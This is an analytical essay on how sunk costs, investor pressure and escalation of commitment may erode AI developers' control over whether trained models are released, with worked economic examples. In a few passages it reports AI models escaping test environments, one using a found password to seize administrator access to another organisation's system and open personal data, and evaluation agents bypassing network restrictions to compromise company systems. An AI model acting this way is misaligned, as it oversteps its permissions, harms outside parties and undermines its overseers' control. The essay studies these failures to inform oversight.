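# Sunk costs, organizational momentum and the loss of control over AI models after training

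## What can still be decided after a model is trained

To train a large AI model, a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI passes text, code and images through a neural network and adjusts billions of numerical parameters (the model's weights) until the network predicts its data well. This phase, called pretraining, takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. In the next phase, post-training, the developer shapes the raw network into something people can use. The two phases together make up a training run. When the run ends, the developer has spent the money but has not yet released the model to the public, and still has to make the release decision, which is whether to ship the model, restrict it, delay it or withhold it.

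Some writers on AI governance hold that developers lose control after training for reasons that have little to do with engineering. The company can still keep the model on its own servers, but on this view it lacks the will to do so, because it has spent a great deal, its investors expect revenue, its rivals are about to ship and its staff have worked for months towards a launch. Others disagree, and developers have sometimes accepted delays to their own disadvantage.

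### From pretraining to release

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues a text fluently but does little else reliably. Nobody yet knows in detail what it can do, because learning to predict the next fragment of text produces broad abilities that the developer never specified. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper with 24 authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argue that these may include dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems on a large scale or guiding an amateur through making a chemical weapon. The developer can continue working on the base model, put it aside or abandon it. Abandoning it wastes the training run, but technically requires only leaving the files alone.

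In post-training, the developer trains the base model further on worked examples and by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scorer grades the attempts and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. At this stage, the developer can still train the model to refuse dangerous requests, remove a task that rewards bad habits, or retry from an earlier saved copy without repeating pretraining. It can also pause training. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, an account of the filing that preceded the company's public share sale, reports that Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the simulated settings in which a model practises) in 2026.

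In practice, evaluation overlaps with post-training. Anderljung and colleagues want testers, including outside experts, to look for dangerous capabilities and check how well people can control the model. They want the results to determine whether the model is deployed without restrictions, deployed with safeguards or not deployed. Tests are less conclusive than this scheme implies. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic told prospective investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it cannot guarantee it will recognise every capability it ought to restrict. A developer in doubt can repeat the tests, wait for better ones or plan a narrower release.

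Testing a model can cause harm even if the model is never released. NDTV reported that four of Anthropic's models got out of their test environments and into real computer systems after an error left the environment connected to the internet. The sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours. An early version of one model, working on an unsolvable task, found a stored password, used it to gain administrator access to another organisation's system, changed settings there and opened an individual's personal data.

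A developer can also still decide how a trained model is used inside the company. Staff use new models to write code and help with research, often before any customer has access. The company can limit what such a model can access, monitor it and switch it off. But staff may keep using a model that the company has decided not to release, and it presumably becomes harder to give up as their work comes to depend on it.

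A company can open a model in stages, first to selected testers and then to a limited set of customers, to gain experience with outside users without full exposure. Because they all reach the model through the company's servers, the company can cap usage, screen requests with classifiers (programs that flag or block dangerous content), check customers' identities and close accounts. Anthropic concedes that users may find ways around the classifiers, that someone may disable them by accident, and that identity checks vary with how a customer buys access, as NDTV Profit reported.

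What a developer can still change after general release depends on whether it has released the model's weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access, so it can still add safeguards, remove features or withdraw the model, though withdrawal disrupts everyone who has built on it. The developer of an open-weight model puts the weights online for anyone to copy and cannot recall the copies. Anderljung and colleagues want developers to repeat their risk assessments after release whenever new information or techniques change what a model can do, but only the developer of a closed model can act on the results for every user at once.

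Also, a developer can keep a model closed only as long as nobody steals its weights. NDTV reported that Anthropic delayed pretraining a new base model by more than a month to strengthen its defences against weight theft. The delay came before pretraining began, when the company had no finished model to hold back, although the headline was about a halt in training.

### Technical and institutional control

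Being able to take these steps is different from being in a position to decide on them. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) is built on this difference, which it describes as one between technical and institutional control. Technical control concerns whether anyone can monitor, constrain or stop an AI system, while institutional control concerns whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to use those abilities. Institutional control depends on technical control, since nobody can stop what they cannot see or shut down a system that resists them, but technical control can exist without institutional control. A company may have a working off switch that protects no one because the engineer who notices the warning has no authority to use it and the executive with that authority hears of the warning a month late.

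The paper also describes a release as "the last of potentially hundreds of decisions". Earlier choices about which training environments to filter, which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor can make the release all but inevitable before anyone formally considers it. Someone who can decide only the launch date may therefore have very little authority. The paper proposes named decision-makers and an outside supervisor with the power to stop a release.

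They argue that organisations give control away, "one delegation at a time", until nobody is in a position to refuse. The main incident they discuss supports this only in part. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations bypassed network restrictions. They compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and parts of those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. OpenAI could presumably have halted the evaluations at any point in those two months. Institutional control failed because the company did not understand the problem soon enough, so the incident is a poor example of a company that knows about a danger and goes ahead regardless.

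The paper presents itself as an argument, not a study. It draws on the events of September 2026 and on fifty older mechanisms, from the football referee to the bank supervisor, but does not test which kinds of company stop. Three of its authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review it recommends. Its definitions still hold, because having a switch is different from having someone able to use it, however often companies fail to use it.

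Timing complicates both kinds of control. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but cannot foresee what will need changing. By the time they see the harm, society depends on the technology, and change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming". *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) quotes Collingridge in defence of the European Union's AI Act. It points out that he did not think the dilemma insurmountable, and it recommends rules that adapt as evidence comes in. When a model is finished but unreleased, testers can begin to learn what may need changing, and withdrawing the model would disrupt society very little because no hospital or bank depends on it yet. By Collingridge's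 reasoning, this should be one of the better moments for control. If developers find it hard to stop even then, the difficulty probably comes from the company's accounts, investors, rivals and plans.

### What training costs

Outsiders can only roughly estimate how much money a company has already spent on a model when it decides whether to release it. The most recent detailed figures come from Anthropic's S-1, the registration document that American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025. Subtracting the $2.38 billion cost of serving paying customers and at most $640 million for free use leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use. That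 is about five times the outlet's estimate of $1.20 billion for the same period of 2025.

The $5.93 billion is still not the cost of one model, because it includes research into systems that do not exist yet and whatever computing Anthropic's own staff used. The company runs its chips as a single pool and does not disclose how it divides the pool between training, research and serving, so nobody can work out the cost of any one closed model of 2026 from the total. Anthropic is even vaguer about single runs, which it says may take weeks or months, cost "many millions of dollars" and fail, according to *Anthropic IPO*, a Financial Express article on the amended prospectus.

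The same article gives a far larger figure for the purchase commitments and leases Anthropic had entered into by 30 September 2026. They were worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. Most of this money is committed for future years and will pay for future models and for serving customers. Treating it as the cost of a finished model would exaggerate the financial stakes of one release.

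The revenue a company would lose by delaying a model's release may influence its decision more than the money it has already spent on training. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the last quarter before its prospectus appeared came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Customers evidently switch to new models quickly. But Anthropic would not have lost all of that revenue by holding back its newest model, since some customers would have kept paying for the previous one. How many would have left depends on what rivals were selling at the time.

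### The claim in four premises

The claim that developers lose control through their own reluctance has several parts, and the evidence for them differs in kind.

1. The developer of a closed model keeps the technical means to withhold it.
2. Much of the evidence of danger arrives only once the model exists.
3. By then, past spending, investors, rivals and the organisation's own commitment weigh against using those means.
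4. Developers therefore lose control mainly because they are unwilling to use it.

Anderljung and colleagues take the first premise for granted when they list not deploying a model among a developer's options. The premise is hard to dispute for today's closed models, but it is limited. Withholding a model from customers does not contain it during testing, as the intrusions at Anthropic and OpenAI showed. It also does not stop similar capabilities from becoming available elsewhere. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that freely downloadable models trail closed ones by only about four months. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that they assume reliable containment and shutdown. They also say that no institutional arrangement helps when a system acts faster than a person can respond.

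Anderljung and colleagues also support premise 2, that evidence arrives late, by arguing that dangerous capabilities can appear unpredictably and escape detection. They still think developers can learn something in advance, since they recommend risk assessments before training and advise against large jumps in capability between generations. Later events have strengthened the premise. Anthropic found its own intrusions by scanning roughly 141,000 records of past evaluations already in its files, but it ran the scan only after OpenAI had disclosed its incident, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount.

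Pressure to proceed (premise 3) has the most advocates. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, Grey and Segerie (2025) describe how competition contributes to it. One company cuts its safety testing to ship sooner and gains ground, and the others cut theirs to keep up. All of them end up with less testing than they would have liked and in much the same relative positions. Grey and Segerie also warn that a developer may discover a risk and release anyway, as tobacco companies did with cancer and Ford did with the Pinto's fuel tank. These cases show that firms are capable of this, but they come from other industries and don't show how often AI developers do it. Grey and Segerie note that drug makers compete just as hard but seldom race to the bottom on safety, because regulators and courts make it too expensive.

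Rosenbacke and colleagues say investors have bet on speed and will not let the companies slow down. They attribute this to how companies, capital and countries fit together, not to greed. When they wrote in October 2026, Anthropic was still preparing to list its shares. On 18 November, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had priced 980 million shares at $83 each. It had already warned buyers in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to less careful competitors, according to Yeni Şafak, and that pauses in training could delay revenue, according to NDTV. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI commentator who writes as thezvi, reads the company as playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and as unwilling to slow development unless the rest of the industry does the same.

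A prospectus is weak evidence that financial pressure prevents a company from pausing. The law requires companies to list what might hurt their shareholders, so a warning that pauses are costly shows that managers have noticed the cost, not that it has ever decided anything. The same filing records that Anthropic delayed pretraining for more than a month while it expected to sell shares. This is some evidence against the unqualified claim that financial pressure rules out a slowdown, although delaying training by a month is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a finished model.

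The conclusion (premise 4) does not follow from the other three. Pressure can weigh against a choice without preventing it. Justifying the word "mainly" would also require comparing the cases in which a developer recognised a danger and shipped the model even though it could have withheld it with those in which the developer missed the danger or could not contain it, such as OpenAI's two months of unread warnings. The premises do not make that comparison. Anthropic expects that there may be more cases of the second kind. Its models now contribute to its own research, and it told investors that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

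Rosenbacke and colleagues would answer that this treats two problems as one. People may fail to understand a system because it exceeds their science, or because somebody built the next one before they had finished checking the last. They regard the second as a choice, since checking takes time and developers racing each other don't allow for it. Whether a given failure counts for or against the claim then depends on whether the evaluators would have found what they missed if they had been given another three or six months with the model, which can be tested only by waiting.

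## Sunk costs and the costs that still lie ahead

When a training run ends, the developer has already paid for electricity, the use of chips and salaries, and no later decision about the model can recover that money. Economists call money, time or effort that cannot be recovered a sunk cost. They advise decision-makers to ignore sunk costs and compare only the costs and benefits that still depend on their choice, because past spending is the same whichever option they pick.

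In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) describe two friends about to leave for a football game when a blizzard begins. One won his ticket in a radio contest and decides to stay at home. The other paid $12 for his and insists on going because he does not want to waste the money. He has lost the $12 whether he goes or not, so he should consider only whether he would enjoy the game more than he would hate sitting in the snow. Arkes and Blumer call his mistake the sunk-cost effect, in which people become more inclined to continue with something after putting money, effort or time into it.

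A developer that releases a doubtful model because it cost so much to train makes the same mistake. But a developer can also become more willing to go ahead after training without making any mistake. The two friends hold identical tickets, so only the $12 can explain why they behave differently. A firm's position, however, changes after training because it now has a product it can sell.

### Three thresholds for one model

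Suppose a firm expects to spend $1,000 million on training a model, earn $1,500 million from customers, and spend $400 million on running the model for them. (These figures are invented.) The firm also has an expected liability, L, for harm the model causes. L is the sum of the possible damages, fines and settlements, each weighted by its probability.

| Decision, in $ million | The firm goes ahead if | Highest acceptable L |
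|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,500 − 400 − 1,000 − L > 0 | 100 |
| After training | 1,500 − 400 − L > 0 | 1,100 |
| After training, if withholding feels like a loss of 200 | 1,500 − 400 − L > −200 | 1,300 |

Before training, all the costs lie ahead, and the project makes money only if the liability is below 100. After training, the 1,000 is spent whether or not the firm releases the model. Withholding the model brings in nothing and releasing it brings in 1,100 less the liability, so the firm does better by releasing whenever the liability is below 1,100. The last row includes the sunk-cost effect. If withholding the model feels to the managers like losing 20 percent of the training cost, they will release it even at a loss, as long as that loss, not counting the training cost, is under 200.

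If the liability is 600, the project as a whole loses 500, and a firm that had known of the liability in advance would never have trained the model. Once the model exists, however, releasing it means an overall loss of 500, while withholding it means losing the full 1,000, so the firm has a sound financial reason to release it. Ordinary economics accounts for 1,000 of the threshold's rise from 100 to 1,300, and bias accounts for the other 200. A course in decision-making might help the managers correct the bias, but the 1,000 does not result from an error.

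People who want a project to survive can exploit sunk costs. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who said the trick was to get plants under construction before the industry's opponents found out, because nobody sensible would abandon a project worth $2.5 billion. They treat this as a strategic use of the sunk-cost fallacy. The strategy might work just as well on a perfectly rational government because, as Northcraft and Neale (1986) noted, a little more spending near the end of a project with large initial costs often brings a large return, even if that return never covers the original outlay. By the same logic, a developer that trains a model first and consults regulators afterwards has improved its bargaining position, whether or not it meant to.

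The first threshold assumes that the firm learns nothing new during training and releases whatever it has trained. But much of the evidence about danger arrives late, and a firm that trusts itself to withhold a bad model can reasonably take more risk at the start. Suppose there is a 95 percent chance that the liability will be zero and a 5 percent chance that it will be 3,000. The expected liability is 150, which is above the threshold of 100. But if the firm will find out before release, and will withhold the model in the bad case, it can expect to earn 95 percent of 1,100, or 1,045, from a run that costs 1,000. Training is then worthwhile, but only because the firm will withhold a bad model. Even the biased managers would withhold it if the liability were 3,000. If the liability were 1,200, they would release the model and lose 100 by doing so.

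The thresholds leave out harm to outsiders that the firm never pays for. Suppose a release causes expected harm of 5,000, spread over people who mostly cannot trace it to the model or prove their case, and the firm expects to pay 300 of it. The firm will release the model with or without the bias, so curing the bias would not help the people who bear the other 4,700. An unbiased manager would do better to withhold the model only if the firm expected to pay more than 22 percent of the harm. Developers may also count harm to strangers for moral reasons, and some say they do. That standard is stricter than their financial interests require, and the sums they give up by following it are largest just after training.

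The 400 for serving customers may not all be avoidable either. If the firm has contracted to buy that computing and has no other use for it, it will pay the 400 even if it withholds the model, and the unbiased threshold rises to 1,500.

### A manager who minds the loss

The third threshold has a formal version in corporate finance. Guenzel's *In Too Deep* studies companies that buy other businesses and must later decide whether to keep them. His model has three dates. At the first, a manager buys a business for a total cost C. She knows part of this cost when she agrees to the deal, and chance settles the rest soon afterwards. At the second date, she learns X, the gain or loss from combining the business with her own firm, and decides whether to keep the business or sell it for a price P. If she keeps it, she receives X straight away and a further payment Z at the third date. She has known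 about Z from the start.

An ordinary manager sells if P is greater than X + Z. Guenzel's "sunk cost manager" also suffers a penalty of κC when she sells, where κ (the Greek letter kappa) measures how much she minds. She therefore sells only if

P − κC > X + Z.

If κ is zero, she is an ordinary manager. Guenzel assumes that other firms compete to buy the business and expect it to be worth Z to them, so P equals Z and the condition simplifies to X < −κC. The ordinary manager sells the business as soon as combining it with her firm loses money. The sunk cost manager tolerates any loss smaller than κC, so the more she paid for the business, the worse it has to perform before she sells it.

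For a release decision, keeping the business corresponds to releasing the model, and selling it corresponds to withholding the model. C is the training cost of 1,000, P is zero if a withheld model is worth nothing, and κ is 0.2, the invented 20 percent. The earlier result depends on that percentage. Finishing the training raises any firm's threshold by the full training cost, and the bias adds κ times that cost, so the bias can outweigh the ordinary economics only if κ is greater than 1. Withholding the model would then have to feel worse than losing the entire training cost a second time.

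Guenzel has a good reason for splitting the cost into a known part and a chance part. A manager who knowingly pays more for a business usually expects more from it, so her reluctance to sell may come from confidence and have nothing to do with what she paid. The chance part is different, because in the model it says nothing about how good the business is, and an ordinary manager would ignore it. (In real mergers, Guenzel found that companies were less likely to sell businesses whose price had gone up by chance after they signed.)

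An equivalent test in AI would need two training runs that produced equally good models at different costs, perhaps because the price of renting chips jumped halfway through one of them. Outsiders can't make this comparison without knowing what individual runs cost. Observing that developers are keenest to release their most expensive models would not be enough, because a larger run generally produces a more capable model, which is worth more to customers.

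The penalty κC describes the manager's reluctance without explaining it. Guenzel says that researchers have not agreed on the mental process behind it, and discusses two main candidates. One is prospect theory, an account of risky choice by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and each further loss hurts less than the one before. A manager who already counts the training bill as a loss might care less about adding a lawsuit to it. The other is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own earlier choices. Dropping the model would mean admitting that training it was a mistake. A new manager should be less prone to dissonance because she has no earlier choice to defend, but she might still see the training bill in the accounts and count it as a loss.

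In the model, the manager can only keep the business or sell it. Guenzel also excluded partial sales from his data to focus on companies that had fully given up on a purchase. AI developers have more options, since they can delay a model or offer it to only a few customers, and neither choice forces anyone to write off the training run. The penalty for delay is probably much smaller than that for withholding a model for good. If so, sunk costs better explain why a developer would refuse to abandon a model than why it would refuse to wait three months.

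### Finishing a project and using a product

Suppose someone with a theatre ticket is invited to dinner the same evening. She would prefer the dinner, but she goes to the play because she has paid for it. The sunk-cost effect is also usually used to explain why Britain and France kept funding Concorde, the supersonic airliner, when it was far over budget and its commercial prospects were doubtful. Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, argue that researchers have too often treated these two kinds of decision as the same. They call the theatregoer's choice a utilization decision, because she is deciding whether to use something she has paid for. They call the governments' choice a progress decision, because it was about whether to pay more to finish something.

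Roth and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of decision by whether the decision-maker has to invest more money to get the benefit, and whether the benefit is available now or depends on completing the project. The theatregoer has paid in full and can see the play that evening, whereas the two governments had to keep paying and would have had no airliner if they had stopped.

Releasing a finished model is mostly a utilization decision. The developer has paid for the training, the model works, and revenue can start as soon as customers have access. The first criterion causes some difficulty, because the developer must keep paying to serve those customers. But these payments rise and fall with use, like petrol for a car the driver already owns, and they don't bring the model any closer to completion. A bigger difference is that the theatregoer can go to dinner instead, while a developer that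 withholds its new model may have only last year's model to sell. That would explain its eagerness to release even without any bias.

Repairing an unsafe model is a progress decision on both criteria, because the developer has to pay for another round of post-training and the benefit depends on whether that round succeeds. The decision about a model can change from one kind to the other within a week. Executives may be deciding on Monday whether to ship it, learn from evaluators on Wednesday that it helps amateurs break into computer networks, and be deciding by Friday how much to spend on fixing it. A release decision combines both kinds if the company must first build a new safeguard, such as a classifier.

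The classification matters because time seems to affect the two kinds of decision in opposite ways. In the experiments that Roth and colleagues reviewed, the sunk-cost effect weakened with delay in utilization decisions, as people gradually stopped thinking about what they had paid, but was stronger after a long delay in progress decisions. If this carries over to AI developers, a waiting period between the end of training and the release decision should make it easier to withhold a model, while a long series of repairs should make it harder to give one up.

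Some reluctance to abandon a model may be useful, because a developer that wants to keep it may pay to make it safe. But if the repairs keep failing, the developer will have spent still more, and the only options left may be to release the model as it is or write everything off.

But it is far from certain that the pattern carries over. Most of the experiments gave people, often students, hypothetical choices. In progress decisions, spending also usually continues as time passes, so it is hard to know whether the time or the money strengthens the effect. Roth and colleagues say evidence is missing on people who invest, wait while spending very little, and only then decide, and they ask for studies of this case. A developer waiting for evaluators to test a finished model is in a similar position.

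### When past spending is a reason to continue

The economists McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that responding to sunk costs is rational in a broad range of situations. Past spending may carry information, the decision-maker may have a reputation to consider, or money and time may be limited.

Their argument about information depends on how the chance of success changes as spending mounts. In an earlier version of the paper, which the online essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* quotes at length, they consider a project whose total cost nobody knows in advance. If a key is in one of ten drawers, the first drawer has a 10 percent chance of containing it. After eight empty drawers, the next one has a 50 percent chance. The effort already spent is a good reason to continue, because it means success is closer. Past spending is uninformative only if the chance of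 finishing with the next dollar stays the same however much the investor has spent.

The same reasoning can also justify stopping. Suppose half of all serious flaws in AI models respond to retraining, with an even chance of success in each round, and the other half never respond. The first round has a 25 percent chance of working. If it fails, the second has about a 17 percent chance, and if that fails, the third has a 10 percent chance. Each failure makes it more likely that the flaw will never respond, so a developer that learned from its past spending would become less willing to pay for another repair, the reverse of the sunk-cost effect. If the model is already finished, the argument hardly applies, because there is nothing left to complete. The training bill may suggest how capable the model is, but greater capability can mean more danger as well as more revenue.

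McAfee and colleagues also point out that a large loss may be a sign that a project's returns vary widely. Such a project can be worth continuing for the chance of a very good result, as long as the investor can drop it if things go badly. That condition is hard to meet in AI, because a developer may be able to withdraw a model but cannot undo the harm it has already done. Where outsiders bear most of the harm, the developer may also overvalue the gamble.

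Past spending can also serve as a reminder. *Mnemonomics* (2011), an economics paper, argues that an investor who has forgotten why she started a project can infer from what she paid that she had good reasons. In its experiment, people whose memory the researchers had restricted leaned towards continuing when sunk costs were high, while people with full information leaned the other way. A company can also forget why it started a training run when the people who approved it have moved on. But a written record of their reasons would be a better guide than the amount spent, and even those reasons date from before anyone had tested the model.

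A reputation for finishing what it starts may help a company recruit staff and reassure customers, but concern for reputation can also lead managers to make bad decisions. An executive who cancels a billion-dollar model reveals that she misjudged it, so it may be rational for her to press on even when the company would be better off stopping. A developer might also want to be known for holding back models it has doubts about, in which case its reputation would be a reason to stop.

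Limits on money and time are harder to dismiss. If the training run used up the budget, the firm can't respond to a bad evaluation by training a different model, and this one may be its only chance of earning anything before its cash runs out. The past spending matters here because it has reduced the firm's options. An economist following the standard rule would take that into account, so McAfee and colleagues are objecting to a careless use of the rule, in which the decision-maker ignores the sum already spent and forgets that spending it has changed her situation.

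In research summarised by the business school IESE, Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie argue that persistence can be reasonable because people's preferences are often incomplete. Someone who cannot rank two options still has to pick one, and sticking with that choice keeps them consistent. Executives weighing revenue against a small chance of disaster may well be in this position. But consistency is a weak reason to keep to a plan after an evaluation has revealed a danger that nobody knew about when making the plan.

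The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested that people can use their dislike of waste to keep to a plan. Someone who knows she will be tempted to stay at home can buy theatre tickets in advance, so that she goes to avoid wasting them. Steele (1996), in *Nozick on Sunk Costs*, replies that Nozick's criticisms don't refute the economists' rule of ignoring sunk costs, since it follows from a more general principle that the cost of any choice is the best alternative it rules out. Even if Nozick is right, his device helps only someone whose earlier plan was wiser than her later impulse. A developer that has just received its first serious safety results is probably wiser now than when it approved the training run.

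Organisations may also persist for reasons unrelated to anyone's psychology. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* observes that the British government privately considered Concorde a commercial disaster, but political and legal obstacles kept Britain and France from pulling out. The decision was bad for taxpayers, but on the essay's reading, the politicians and officials who kept the project going were competently serving their own interests. The same may be true of a company that ships a model because of its contracts, its rivals or its managers' careers.

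### How much of a training run is sunk

The three thresholds rest on the assumption that a withheld model is worth nothing. The money spent on a training run cannot be recovered, but some of what it bought can still be useful. If the fault came from post-training, the developer can start again from the base model.

Suppose that post-training accounted for 200 of the original 1,000. Repeating it costs 200, the delay costs 100 in lost revenue, and the repaired model carries an expected liability of only 50. Repairing the model before releasing it would net 1,500 − 100 − 400 − 200 − 50 = 750. Releasing it immediately would net 1,100 minus the expected liability. An unbiased firm will therefore release the unrepaired model only if its expected liability is below 350, whereas without the option of repair it would have accepted anything below 1,100. If discarding the first round of post-training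 feels like losing 20 percent of what it cost, the threshold rises by 40, to 390. The option of repair therefore affects the decision far more than the bias, although its effect is smaller if the repair might not work.

A developer can still benefit from a model it never sells. Its staff can use the model for their own work or to produce training data for a successor, and they will have learned something from building it. These benefits reduce the developer's loss, but they don't make withholding the model more attractive than it would otherwise be, because the developer would get most of them either way.

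A base model also loses value over time. Customers move to newer models quickly, so few may buy a repaired model that arrives a year late. Some faults come from pretraining. If the model acquired a dangerous ability then, another round of post-training may only teach it to refuse the obvious requests. To remove the ability itself, the developer might have to change the data and repeat the pretraining, which in this example would cost 800.

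## Escalation of commitment and the evidence for it

Management researchers use the term escalation of commitment for persisting with a chosen course despite evidence that it is failing. A developer that pays for a third round of repairs to a model after two have failed may have good reason to think the next one will work, but it may also be unwilling to admit that the model is not worth saving.

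Roth and colleagues count the sunk-cost effect as only one of many possible causes of escalation. An executive whose job depends on a project, for example, may cling to it even if it has cost very little. The cause matters because it affects who should make the release decision. If people persist to defend their own earlier choices, a newcomer should judge a doubtful model more soberly than the executive who approved its training. If they persist because the work is nearly finished, the newcomer will probably feel the same temptation.

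### Why people persist

Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012) observed in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* that scholars had studied escalation for over 35 years and proposed various explanations, but had made little effort to compare them systematically. Five of these explanations could plausibly apply to an AI developer.

One explanation for escalation is self-justification. People continue with their own projects to avoid the cognitive dissonance of dropping them. While they continue, they can still believe that their original decision was sound, and events may yet prove them right.

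Another explanation is that people see stopping a project as accepting a certain loss, and continuing as a chance to recover it. Suppose a company has lost $100 million and could spend another $20 million for a 10 percent chance of earning back the full $120 million. The company should refuse, because that chance is worth only $12 million. But prospect theory holds that each further loss hurts less than the one before. If so, losing $120 million feels only slightly worse than losing $100 million, and breaking even would feel far better than either, so the gamble can be tempting. More spending does sometimes recover a loss, and Staw (1981) argued in *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action* that this possibility can draw people into a cycle of growing commitment.

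Arkes and Blumer thought people continue because they do not want to appear wasteful. In *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste*, Zhu (2025) repeated three later studies of this motive and reproduced the results of two. In one of the two, participants rated minimising waste as their most important reason. But a dislike of waste cannot be the whole explanation. *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects*, a preprint, describes a task in which stopping wasted nothing, and people who had put effort into it were still more likely to persist. They also persisted more when a partner had made the effort, which self-justification does not easily explain either, because nobody needs to justify work that someone else did.

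People may also want to finish for the sake of finishing. After months of work, a manager who began a project to make money may simply want to see it done. This completion effect depends on how much work is left, and it would occur even if the project had cost nothing.

Managers may also persist to protect their careers. Guenzel points out that if board members hate writing off large sums, a chief executive who wants to keep her job may avoid write-offs to please them, even if she doesn't share their bias. Being watched may have a similar effect. In the waste-free task, people were more likely to persist when they believed their partner could see their decision.

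### Responsibility for the original decision

Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, tested self-justification with 240 business students in a role-playing exercise. The students divided research money between two divisions of a company after learning how an earlier investment in one of them had turned out. Staw varied whether the students were personally responsible for that investment and whether it had gone well or badly. Those responsible for a bad investment escalated their commitment by putting more money into the same division.

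Staw varied the students' responsibility for the earlier choice but kept the sum already invested the same, so sunk costs cannot explain the difference between students who had made that choice and those who had not. Because the sum did not vary, the experiment also cannot show whether people find it harder to give up a project that has cost more.

Other researchers have had trouble repeating the result. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, reran the condition in which participants were responsible for a bad investment and observed no escalation. Depending on their personality, participants either cut funding for the division they had chosen earlier or split the money about evenly. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, tried to replicate the result with 365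 people, who simply put more money into the more promising projects. FORRT's catalogue of replications, in its entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, lists that attempt as a failure and another, from 2022, as mixed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found partial support for Staw.

Given this record, we can't assume that an executive who approved a training run will stay committed to the model when the tests go badly, but the failed replications don't rule it out. An exercise with imaginary money may not give participants enough motive to justify their earlier decisions. They lose nothing by giving up on an imaginary division, whereas an executive who has told her board, her staff and the press that a model will be the company's best has much more to justify.

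### Money spent and work remaining

In a field experiment, Arkes and Blumer compared theatre customers who had paid different prices for the same season subscription. Those who had paid more went to more plays over the next six months. Arkes and Blumer also asked people to imagine running a company and deciding whether to continue a project. In the wording that Decision Science News' *Would you throw good money after bad?* reproduces, the company has put $10 million into developing a plane that conventional radar cannot detect. When the project is 90 percent complete, another firm starts selling a plane that radar also cannot detect, and which is much faster and far more economical.

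Arkes and Blumer asked some people whether a company should finish a nearly complete project to develop an inferior plane, and asked others whether it should spend $1 million on researching and developing the same plane. The study had 108 participants, according to Coglode's *Sunk Cost Bias*. People were more willing to go ahead if the company had already spent money on the plane. Arkes and Blumer attributed this to the sunk-cost effect, since the plane had equally poor prospects in both versions.

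However, the company that has spent most of its budget also has a plane that is nearly ready, and people may have wanted to finish the plane regardless of what it had cost. Roth and colleagues list several papers, including one that Conlon and Garland published in 1993, which argue that researchers have often confused the sunk-cost effect with this completion effect. In a 1990 experiment by Garland, people became steadily more willing to fund a project as the share of its budget already spent went up, but they may have assumed that a project that had used 90 percent of its budget was 90 percent done.

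Researchers can separate the effect of money already spent from that of nearness to completion only by varying them independently. They could ask people about one project that has used 90 percent of its budget but has barely started, and another that is almost finished but has cost very little. If people want to abandon the first and complete the second, they are responding to nearness to completion.

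For AI developers, this affects when stopping should be hardest. A company that finds a serious flaw when pretraining is 90 percent complete faces pressure from both the sunk cost and the completion effect. Once training is over, the whole cost is sunk and nothing is left to complete, so the completion effect should disappear unless people inside the company see the launch as the finish line, as many probably do. A developer might then find it easier to withhold a model if it planned the evaluation as the end of the project and treated a launch as a separate project with its own approval.

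Arkes and Blumer also found that people who had incurred a sunk cost inflated their estimates of how likely the project was to succeed. This makes the bias harder to detect, because a manager who has convinced herself that the odds are better than they are will look, to herself and to others, as if she is following the economists' rule.

### How large the effect is in experiments

Roth and colleagues searched the literature from 1976 to 2013 to find the typical size of the sunk-cost effect. They narrowed 360 publications to 45 usable studies, which yielded 100 effect sizes (98 by the count in their abstract). Each effect size compares a group with high sunk costs to a group with low or no sunk costs. The measure, Cohen's d, is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individuals within them.

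| Type of decision | Samples | Average effect (d) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 0.496 | 0.364 to 0.628 |
| Utilization (using something already paid for) | 38 | 0.581 | 0.364 to 0.798 |
| Progress (paying more to finish something) | 62 | 0.443 | 0.272 to 0.615 |

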